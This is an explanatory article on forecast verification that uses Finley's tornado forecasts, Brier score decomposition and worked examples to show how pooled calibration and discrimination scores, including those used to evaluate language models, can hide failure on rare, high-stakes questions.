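# How overall calibration scores can hide failure on rare, high-stakes questions

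## Calibration, discrimination and base rates

Forecast verification is the study of how well forecasts match what later happens. Meteorologists developed most of its methods, which researchers now also use to evaluate language models. The subject began in 1884, when Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes Finley's experiment, which covered 18 districts in the central and eastern United States from March to May. Twice a day, Finley used the surface weather map to mark each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He made 2,803 forecasts, and tornadoes occurred for 51 of them.

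| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast: no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. When an event is rare, someone who never predicts it is nearly always right, which is now called the accuracy paradox.

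Finley did have skill, though. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, repeat Gilbert's comparison of Finley's hits with those expected by chance. Tornadoes came on 1.8% of occasions, so 100 tornado forecasts made at random would have hit about 1.8 of them. Finley hit 28, a little over 15 times as many. Gilbert, and soon after him the philosopher C. S. Peirce, proposed scores that credit a forecaster only with success beyond chance. Finley's miss rate, the share of real events that he failed to flag, was 23 out of 51, or 45%, compared with 100% for a forecaster who always says "no tornado". His false-alarm rate, the share of non-events that he flagged, was 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported, since Finley considered his 800 or so reporting stations too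 few for the territory.

### Base rates and calibration

Finley's forecasts had only two values. A probability forecast can also express doubt, because it gives the chance that an event will happen as a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%). The base rate is the share of questions in a set on which the event happens, here 51 out of 2,803, or 1.8%. A base-rate forecaster gives that number for every question. Such a forecaster knows how common tornadoes are but nothing about any particular day, and is a useful reference because a real forecaster who knows something about individual cases should do better.

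Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The same applies to forecasts of events, so it should rain on one in ten of the days with a 10% forecast of rain. A reliability diagram groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group against that probability. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the forecasts were too high.

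*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) contains an early table of this kind, which sorts 85 rain forecasts into five groups. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters had given a probability below 20%, which is reasonable, but only half the time when they had given 80% or more. A reliability diagram, however, does not show how many forecasts each point represents.

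Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. One takes the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each group, or bin, multiplies it by the bin's share of all forecasts, and adds up the results:

ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |observed frequency − average forecast|

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions. On 80 of them the forecast is 5% and four of the events happen, which is also 5%, so the gap is zero. On the other 20 the forecast is 50% and six happen, which is 30%, so the gap is 0.20. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. This result depends on where one sets the bin boundaries. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain that researchers rarely justify that choice. Guo and colleagues describe a stricter variant for high-risk uses, the maximum calibration error, which is the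 largest gap in any bin, or 0.20 in this example.

The base-rate forecaster has an ECE of zero because all its forecasts fall into one bin, where the forecast is 1.8% and the event happens 1.8% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such forecasts "calibrated by construction". *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a language model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer can look well calibrated and still provide no information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

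### Discrimination

The base-rate forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of events caught against the false-alarm rate as the probability threshold for a warning falls. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

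In an example with five questions, two events happened, with forecasts of 30% and 10%, and three did not, with forecasts of 20%, 5% and 5%. There are six ways to pair an event with a non-event. The event has the higher forecast in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving all five forecasts would leave it at 0.83, because only their order matters. The AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, just as the ECE does not measure ranking. Finley's two-valued forecasts have an AUROC of 0.76. The base-rate forecaster has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because all of its pairs are ties.

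In practice, too, the method that discriminates best may not be the best calibrated. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten methods of estimating whether a model's answer is right, using six reasoning models and questions from medicine, law, finance and other fields. One family of methods had the best discrimination (AUROC 0.672) and another had the best calibration (ECE 0.148).

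### The Brier score, the log score and proper scoring

Some scores reflect both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. In Brier's example, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's original scale, which counts rain and no-rain separately and so runs from 0 to 2. That is 0.095 on the scale now in use, on which forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

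That second figure comes from a general formula. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate b gets a Brier score of b(1−b), which here is 0.3 × 0.7. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the score for a base rate of 10% as 0.09. At 50% it is 0.25, and at Finley's 1.8% it is about 0.018. A low Brier score may therefore mean only that the event is rare, and comparing scores across sets with different base rates can mislead. Hoessly also warns of the opposite problem, that even perfect probabilities will score close to b(1−b) if every case really does carry about the same risk.

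A skill score corrects for the difficulty of the set by dividing the improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement. Brier's forecaster improved on the base-rate forecaster by 0.115 out of a possible 0.21, a skill score of 55%. The Brier score also splits into parts for calibration, discrimination and the base rate.

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance. Reporting 10% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while reporting either 0% or 20% gives a worse score of 0.10. Scoring the plain distance from the outcome instead of its square would be improper. The expected score would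 be 0.18 for reporting 10% but only 0.10 for reporting 0%, so forecasters would do best to report 0% for every rare event.

Finley's percentage correct has a milder fault. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) that it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 10% chance loses nothing by saying so, but would score just as well by saying 1% or 40%.

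The log score, another proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It differs most from the Brier score when that probability is near zero. If an event happens after a forecast of 10%, the Brier score is 0.81 and the log score, with natural logarithms, is 2.3. After a forecast of 1%, they are 0.98 and 4.6, and after 0.1%, they are 0.998 and 6.9. After a forecast of exactly 0%, the Brier score reaches its maximum of 1 and the log score is infinite.

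The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four centres' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log score, the worst possible. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a mistaken forecast of zero probability as an "unforgivable sin".

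### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A weather forecaster announces a probability, but with a language model, evaluators have to choose where to get one. There are three common sources.

The first is the model's token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each candidate. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token for the chosen option can serve as the confidence. For longer answers, one multiplies the token probabilities together, often with a correction for length. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) used a variant called P(True), which shows a model the question with its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of the token for "true". Users often cannot use any of these methods because several large commercial services do not return token probabilities,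 as *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) points out.

One can also ask a model to state its confidence, usually as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the numbers are coarse. Merdjanovska and colleagues had the model Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight values on the whole set, and gave 95% for more than half of the reviews. Its highest value was 98%, so it never implied a probability below 2% for the other label. Such a scale has no suitable number for an event with a true chance of one in a thousand.

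The remaining method is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counting how often each answer comes back. Merdjanovska and colleagues used four samples, so each answer's frequency could only be a multiple of 25%. Finer steps require more samples.

These methods measure different things. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that sampling had the best Brier score but used about ten times the compute, while stated confidence changed with the format of the prompt. Merdjanovska and colleagues found sampling worse than stated confidence at separating right labels from wrong ones (AUROC 0.573 against 0.661). The studies differed in their tasks and in how much sampling they did, so there may be no best method overall. Evaluators therefore need to report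 which kind of confidence they tested. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results of any kind in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

Most research on language models treats confidence as the probability that the model's own answer is right, whereas a forecast is the probability that an event will happen. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, explain why the difference matters. A mathematics problem involves no randomness, so a perfect system would always be right and always have a confidence of 100%. Future events do involve randomness, and the best possible forecast of a fair coin landing heads is 50%. A low probability is therefore a sign of ignorance on a mathematics problem but may be exactly right for a future event.

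On a yes-or-no question, a model's confidence in its answer also gives the probability it assigns to the event, so 98% confidence in "no" means a 2% probability. Pooling the confidences for both answers can hide poor calibration on one of them. Suppose a model screens 1,000 messages for threats and states 90% confidence every time. It answers "harmless" 980 times and is right 895 times, and it answers "threat" 20 times and is right five times. Since 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, but only a quarter of the messages it labels as threats are threats. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) gives the example of a patient diagnosed with disease D at 60% confidence. The patient wants to know how often that diagnosis is right, which can't be determined from the success rate of all diagnoses made at 60%.

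### What makes a question rare and high-stakes

Ebert and Milne treat forecasting as rare-event when the base rate is under 5%, a convention they trace to Murphy. A base rate describes a set of questions, and the event in any one question may be much more or less likely than the base rate. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single real-world event, because the event either happens or does not. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) got around this by running a city-building game 1,000 times from the same starting point and treating the share of runs in which an event occurred as its true probability. They define a tail question as one where that probability is above zero and no more than 5%.

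A rare question is high-stakes when missing the event causes a far greater loss than a false alarm. The ratio of these losses sets the decision threshold, the probability above which someone would act. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the threshold θ as the probability at which θ/(1−θ) equals the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. If the loss from a miss is 99 times as large, the threshold is 1%. Forecasts of 0.5% and 3% then lead to different decisions, while forecasts of 40% and 60% lead to the same one.

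Whether Finley's forecasts were better than always saying "no tornado" also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Finley missed 23 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms, while always saying "no tornado" would have missed all 51 tornadoes and raised no false alarms. His forecasts were better for anyone to whom a missed tornado was more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

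## How a good overall score can hide failure on rare questions

Finley forecast one kind of event, but researchers usually test language models on question sets that mix several kinds. An average over a mixed set depends mostly on the common questions, so good results on those can hide complete failure on the rare ones.

Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which 900 are routine. The forecaster assigns a probability of 90% to 450 of the routine events, and 405 of them happen. The forecaster assigns 10% to the other 450, and 45 of them happen. The remaining 100 questions are about safety, such as whether a particular system will cause a serious accident within a year. The forecaster assigns 2% to each of these accidents, and two of them happen.

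Every forecast matches the observed frequency, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is 0.083, while a base-rate forecaster, who gives all 1,000 questions 45.2%, would score 0.248. The forecaster does very well by both measures, but the forecasts contain no information about which two of the 100 systems will cause an accident.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote *The Finley Affair*, split the Brier score into three terms:

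Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term measures miscalibration, and zero is perfect. The resolution term measures how far the event rates in different groups of forecasts lie from the overall base rate, and higher is better. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, so the forecaster cannot change it.

To derive the formula, one sorts the forecasts into bins so that all forecasts in bin k have the same value, pₖ. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in the bin, N the number in the whole set, fₖ the share of the bin's events that happened, and b the base rate of the whole set. Within bin k, a share fₖ of the forecasts score (1 − pₖ)² because the event happened, and the rest score pₖ². Multiplying out and regrouping gives the bin's average score:

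fₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

Here (pₖ − fₖ)² is the penalty for miscalibration, and fₖ(1 − fₖ) is what the forecaster would have scored by giving exactly fₖ. The next step is to average over the bins, weighting each by its share of all forecasts:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) fₖ(1 − fₖ)

The sum with pₖ in it is already the reliability term. To split the other sum, note that the weighted average of the fₖ is b. The sum therefore equals b − Σ (nₖ/N) fₖ². By the usual formula for a variance, Σ (nₖ/N) fₖ² equals b² + Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)². Substituting this gives b(1 − b) − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)², so the three terms are:

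- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

In the 1,000-question example, reliability is zero and uncertainty is 0.452 × 0.548 = 0.2477. The forecasts of 90%, 10% and 2% each form a bin, which gives:

resolution = 0.45 × (0.9 − 0.452)² + 0.45 × (0.1 − 0.452)² + 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.452)² = 0.1647

The Brier score is then 0 − 0.1647 + 0.2477 = 0.0830.

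In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert gives a shorter derivation that also explains what the terms mean. It compares the forecaster's score with the score after recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the event rate in its bin, and with the score of the base-rate forecaster. Reliability is how much recalibration would improve the forecaster's score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the base-rate forecaster. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) proves that every proper scoring rule, including the log score, splits in the same way.

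Weather forecasters have used the decomposition for decades, but according to *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) it remains underused in machine learning. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) shows that choosing a method by calibration error alone can lead to much worse forecasts. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* had tested ways of recalibrating image classifiers and found that one form of histogram binning gave the lowest calibration error. Histogram binning replaces every probability in a bin with the event rate in that bin. Resin reanalysed the same predictions. In a set of images with 100 classes, each class is a rare event with a base rate of 1%, so the uncertainty term is 0.0099. Averaged over seven models, binning cut the reliability term from 0.00039 to 0.00003, but it also cut resolution from 0.0070 to 0.0013. The Brier score more than doubled,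 and the share of images that the models labelled correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

The derivation above assumed that all forecasts in a bin are equal. In practice, evaluators often group different forecasts into one bin and use their average as pₖ. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, explains that the three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score in general. To correct the sum, one has to add the variance of the forecasts within bins and subtract twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within bins. In an example with 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific, the sum of the three terms exceeded the true score by up to 25% when there were few bins.

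If an evaluator divided the 1,000 questions into five bins of equal width, the 2% and 10% forecasts would share the lowest bin. Resolution would fall to 0.1642, and the three terms would add up to 0.0835 instead of 0.0830. That small difference is more than a quarter of the safety questions' contribution to the whole score. The reliability diagram would also lose its only point for the safety questions.

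Calculating the terms as differences between scores, as Siegert does, avoids the discrepancy, but the terms still depend on the method of recalibration. For 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the last, the reliability term was 0.022 with five bins and 0.010 with a smooth curve. Small samples also bias the estimates.

### Scoring the safety questions separately

The table applies the decomposition to each kind of question and to the whole set.

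| | 900 routine questions | 100 safety questions | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 2% | 45.2% |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.1647 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2500 | 0.0196 | 0.2477 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0196 | 0.0830 |
| Skill score | 64% | 0% | 66.5% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The safety questions have the best Brier score in the table, but only because accidents are rare. Their resolution is zero because the forecaster gave all 100 the same forecast. In *Decomposing the Brier score as simple expectations*, Webster compares calibrated forecasts with little resolution to a mathematician's answer, "technically correct, but unhelpful".

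If the forecaster had known which two systems would cause accidents, the Brier score on the safety questions would have been zero, but the overall score would have improved by only 0.1 × 0.0196 = 0.00196, from 0.0830 to 0.0810. The forecaster could have gained as much by sharpening the routine forecasts from 90% to about 90.3% and from 10% to about 9.7%, while staying calibrated. This would take little more than one correct swap between the two routine groups, in which an event moves from the 10% group to the 90% group and a non-event moves the other way.

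A forecaster without perfect foresight might still narrow the danger to ten systems, giving each of them a 20% chance of an accident and the other 90 systems 0%. If both accidents are among the ten, an inspector could prevent them by checking ten systems instead of 100. Yet the overall Brier score improves by only 0.00036, or less than half of 1%. Chance has a much larger effect, since the original forecaster's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.007 across sets of 1,000 questions with the same mix and the same true probabilities.

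Serious errors can be just as hard to see. A forecaster who gave all 100 safety questions 0%, and so declared both accidents impossible, would worsen the overall Brier score by only 0.00004. The log score would be infinite. But for the original forecasts, the safety questions make up only 3.2% of the total log score and 2.4% of the total Brier score, even though they are 10% of the questions.

### Credit for knowing the kind of question

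Reporting the resolution term next to the reliability term does not solve the problem. In the pooled calculation, the safety questions contribute 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.452)² = 0.0187 to resolution, even though the forecaster could not tell them apart. This contribution comes from knowing that accidents are rarer than routine events. It is more than nine times what the forecaster could gain by knowing which accidents would happen. The pooled skill score, 66.5%, is higher than the skill score on either kind of question.

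Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated this effect with two imaginary islands where nothing about the weather can be predicted beyond the local climate. One island's average temperature was above zero and the other's was equally far below. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and used random draws from the local climate to forecast whether the temperature would be above zero. The forecasts had no skill on either island, but pooling the two produced a positive skill score, which rose as the climates moved apart. When the climates were very different, the forecasts looked almost perfect. A skill score derived from the area under the ROC curve rose in the same way.

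The base rate of a mixed set may also depend on how the questions happen to be worded. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out that Murphy's decomposition suits repeated forecasts of one class of event, such as rain. They studied a tournament whose questions ranged from elections to the spread of disease, and call the base rate of such a set "artificial".

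In the 1,000-question example, suppose someone rewords the 450 routine questions that got a 10% forecast so that each asks whether the event will *not* happen. The forecaster now gives 90% to all 900 routine questions and still gives 2% to the safety questions. The forecaster's beliefs haven't changed, and the Brier score is still 0.0830. But the base rate rises to 81.2% and resolution falls from 0.1647 to 0.0697, with 90% of the new resolution coming from the safety questions. The AUROC is 0.76 for all the questions together but 0.5 within each group, because every question in a group now has the same forecast.

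The AUROC behaves like this because it compares every event with every non-event, including those from different classes. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

λ is the share of pairs in which the event and the non-event come from the same group. With the original wording, the 1,000 questions yield 247,696 pairs. About 18% of them match a routine question with a safety question, and the forecaster ranks 98% of those correctly by giving accidents a lower probability. Only 196 pairs, fewer than one in a thousand, match an accident that happened with one that did not. Ranking all 196 correctly, without changing anything else, would raise the pooled AUROC from 0.9142 to 0.9146.

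Mixing easy and hard questions causes the same problem in research on language models. Earlier studies reported that a model's internal signals at the start of an answer predict whether the answer will be right. Bulut reconstructed one such test, using signals from the first four tokens, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing. This suggests the signals reflected the difficulty of the problem and contained little information about the particular attempt. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a similar gap for a certainty measure based on token scores, with an AUROC of 0.801 between different questions but 0.583 within the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 because over 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

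A better reference forecast is a partial remedy. Siegert argues that the overall base rate is often a poor reference, because a forecaster without a model would still use obvious patterns such as a trend. For the 1,000 questions, the natural reference is a forecaster who knows each class's base rate and gives 50% to routine questions and 2% to safety questions, which would score 0.2270. Measured against this reference, the resolution term is 0.1440, all of it from the routine questions, so the forecaster being evaluated no longer gets credit for knowing a question's class.

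However, the skill score is then 63.4%, almost as high as the 64% on the routine questions alone. The safety questions hardly lower it because they contribute less than 1% of the reference score. Hamill and Juras describe this weighting problem too, in another simulation where the forecasts were useless for one island and good for the other. They used the equitable threat score, which counts correct warnings beyond those expected by chance. When the event was rare on both islands, the combined score was 0.19, about midway between the islands' separate scores of roughly 0 and 0.42. When the event became common on the island with good forecasts, the combined score rose to 0.50, close to that island's own 0.53, so the useless forecasts of the rare event barely affected it.

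The effect was also large in real data. For winter rain forecasts across the United States, the pooled score was about 0.415. When places were grouped by how often heavy rain fell there, the average of the groups' scores was about 0.28.

Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately if there are enough data. If a single number is needed, they suggest averaging the groups' skill scores, weighted by group size, which gives 57.6% for the 1,000 questions. This average still gives routine questions most of the weight when they outnumber the others. They also advise checking that a forecaster who knows only the base rates is scored as having no skill. The pooled measures fail that check here, since the forecaster who gives 50% and 2% gets a skill score of 8.4% and an AUROC of 0.59.

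Some recent studies of language models keep their datasets separate. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) compares the terms of the decomposition only within each dataset, because the uncertainty term differs between datasets. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) calculates the AUROC on each of four sets of questions and averages the results instead of pooling the answers.

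### Errors that cancel inside a bin

In the examples so far, the forecaster was calibrated on the safety questions and lacked only discrimination. Pooling can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 5% probability to each of 10,000 events, and 500 of them happen. The observed frequency is exactly 5%, so this bin adds nothing to the reliability term or the ECE.

| | Questions | Expected events at 5% | Actual events | Observed frequency |
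|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 450 | 405 | 4.5% |
| Safety | 1,000 | 50 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Whole bin | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 5.0% |

The forecaster slightly overestimated the probability of routine events and gave safety events a probability little more than half their actual frequency. These errors cancel because 45 fewer routine events and 45 more safety events occurred than expected. Narrower bins would not separate the errors, since all 10,000 forecasts give the same probability.

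If a missed safety event is 13 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is the better choice whenever the probability of an event is above 1/14, or about 7.1%. Someone who trusts the forecast of 5% will not act on any of the 1,000 safety questions and will miss 95 events, which is as bad as 1,235 false alarms. Acting on all of them would have caused only 905 false alarms. Yet correcting both groups' forecasts would improve the bin's Brier score by just 0.0002, from 0.0475 to 0.0473.

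Two classes of question can also fall into the same bin by accident. If the forecaster in the 1,000-question example had given every safety question 10%, five times the actual rate, those forecasts would have joined the 450 routine ones at 10%. Of the 550 events in that bin, 47 happened, or 8.5%. An evaluator would see a gap of 1.5 percentage points instead of the 8-point gap on the safety questions, and an ECE of only 0.008.

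Statisticians call the loss from such hidden differences grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the average variance of the true probabilities among cases that got the same forecast. *Beyond calibration* (2022) develops ways to estimate a lower bound on it. The estimate must correct for binning, because putting different forecasts into one bin adds variance that the forecaster didn't cause.

Grouping loss also occurs in language models. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) used a decision tree to divide questions with similar confidence into subgroups with different rates of correct answers. The loss was substantial for these subgroups and for ones the researchers had defined, and models behaved differently on popular and less popular subjects. A calibration curve for all questions would average over these differences. An evaluator who wants to find them has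 to know which groups to look for or have enough data to discover the groups.

### Rare questions in a forecasting benchmark

Forecasting benchmarks combine common and rare events in one score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 questions, of which 50 have a base rate of 50% and 50 concern rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who always predicted the base rate for each group would get a Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second, for an average of about 0.149.

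Suppose one forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% to all the even-odds questions. Their average Brier score is (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate of the rare events but has some skill on the even-odds questions. They score 0.0475 on the rare events and 0.15 on the even-odds questions, for an average of (0.15 + 0.0475) / 2, or about 0.10. A benchmark that ranks forecasters by average Brier score would put the second one clearly ahead.

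That forecaster does not need to be especially good. Calibrated forecasts of about 82% and 18% on the even-odds questions would give the score of 0.15, and forecasts of about 72% and 28% would be enough to tie with someone who foresaw every rare event.

Paleka and colleagues go further and state that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. Whether this is true depends on how rare the events are. Telling 40% from 60% improves the Brier score on even-odds questions by 0.01. With equal numbers of each kind of question, perfect foresight about the rare events improves the overall score by less than this skill does only if their base rate is below about 1%. At 5%, it improves the score by nearly five times as much. But many events that people most want to foresee are rarer than 1%, and the statement is correct for those.

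## The case for overall calibration and average scores

Defenders of calibration and the Brier score can accept all of this arithmetic. They argue that people can act directly on a probability only if it is calibrated, and that a proper score averaged over all questions already rewards discrimination. They think most complaints come from misreading the scores.

### Why decisions need calibrated probabilities

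*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calibrated forecaster who predicts a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and an 80% chance on the other half. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% makes the right choice on 80% of days, and no other rule based on the forecast alone would do better. More generally, forecasts are calibrated if and only if people who treat them as true probabilities could never do better by consistently swapping one action for another, whatever the costs and benefits of their decision.

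Good discrimination offers no such guarantee. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend more extensive surgery if that probability is at least 10%. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the model had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but put every woman below the 10% threshold. Doctors who followed the model would advise all 434 women with cancer against the surgery they needed.

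Calibration error also limits how much a user can lose by taking the forecasts at face value. If the best possible result of a decision is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, the average loss, compared with the best consistent response to the forecasts, is at most twice the ECE. With an ECE of 0.01, nobody loses more than 0.02 per decision on average. This limit is reassuring for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. On this scale a miss loses 1 and a false alarm about 0.01, so someone who ignored the forecasts and took precautions every time would lose at most about 0.01 per decision, which is already below the 0.02 limit.

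Evaluators also have to estimate calibration error from a sample. If a forecaster never gives the same probability twice, each forecast has only one outcome, and someone with hindsight could always replace it with 0% or 100%. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that, for this reason, any measure that protects people who take forecasts exactly at face value can show a large error for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, however large the sample.

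Their remedy is for users to round forecasts before acting on them, which can work badly for rare events. In the best earlier method, the number of rounding steps grows with the cube root of the number of forecasts, so 1,000 forecasts would allow steps of roughly 10 percentage points. Since the method rounds down, every forecast below 10% would become 0%. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a measure that is more accurate for the same amount of data, but it also relies on rounding.

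The argument from decisions assumes that the user knows only the forecast. In a November 2024 post on the *Statistical Modeling* blog, Jessica Hullman objects that a doctor may learn things from talking to a patient that are not in the model's data. Forecasts calibrated on those data may then not be enough for the doctor to find the best decision.

### The call to report calibration for every benchmark

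Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result for a language model to include a calibration score. They propose that leaderboards add a column for it and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings. This would take little extra work, because the score requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer, and most current benchmarks already provide both. Calibration is harder to measure for open-ended writing, where many different answers may be acceptable.

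Proponents of overall calibration scores argue that developers optimise what they measure. Training models to follow instructions and to please human raters has made them more accurate but worse calibrated, and accuracy scores do not show the decline in calibration. Poor calibration can also distort research, because researchers use models to grade other models, write training data and choose which examples people should label.

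Their main example, however, depends on discrimination as well as calibration. Of two models that are right 90% of the time, they prefer the one whose confidence tracks its correctness, because users can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Good calibration does not guarantee this. One model might state 90% confidence in every answer, while another states 100% for 80 answers, all of them right, and 50% for another 20, half of them right. Both are right 90% of the time and have an ECE of zero, but only the second helps users find the errors. A column for the Brier score would show the difference, at 0.09 for the first model and 0.05 for the second.

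Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the size of the confidence numbers. They also acknowledge that standard calibration metrics do not detect actions that AI systems take with very low probability, a gap that matters for rare events.

### What a proper score rewards

The Brier score is strictly proper, so forecasting the true probabilities gives a better expected score than any other forecast. Van Calster and colleagues write that a proper measure "cannot be fooled". If people's risks differ, a forecaster who gives everyone the base rate will therefore have a worse expected score than one who reports each person's true risk.

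Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The index of prediction accuracy*, add that the AUROC cannot distinguish useless models from harmful ones. They compare a model that gives every patient the base rate, one that gives each patient a random probability, and one that picks 0% or 100% at random. All three have an AUROC of 0.5, yet the third model could lead a doctor to treat healthy patients and turn away sick ones. If half the patients have the disease, the models' Brier scores are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50 respectively, which ranks them correctly, since lower scores are better.

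Evaluators can also use an overall score without knowing what people will do with the forecasts. Kattan and Gerds divide medical prediction into two steps. Researchers first look for the model with the best probabilities, and doctors and patients then decide what to do. Two patients with the same risk may reasonably choose differently. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, so a score designed for one threshold would suit only some of them.

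Van Calster and colleagues still do not think good calibration and discrimination are enough to justify using a model. They recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution of forecasts for patients with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical utility that accounts for the harm from each kind of error.

The Brier score also penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Hoessly shows that a forecast off by ε adds ε² to the expected score, whatever the true probability. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.10 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125. Lower scores are better, so the forecast that the event is impossible scores better than the one that warns of it, although most people would probably prefer the warning. This objection applies to squared error but not to all proper scores, since the log score would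 rank the 25% forecast higher.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

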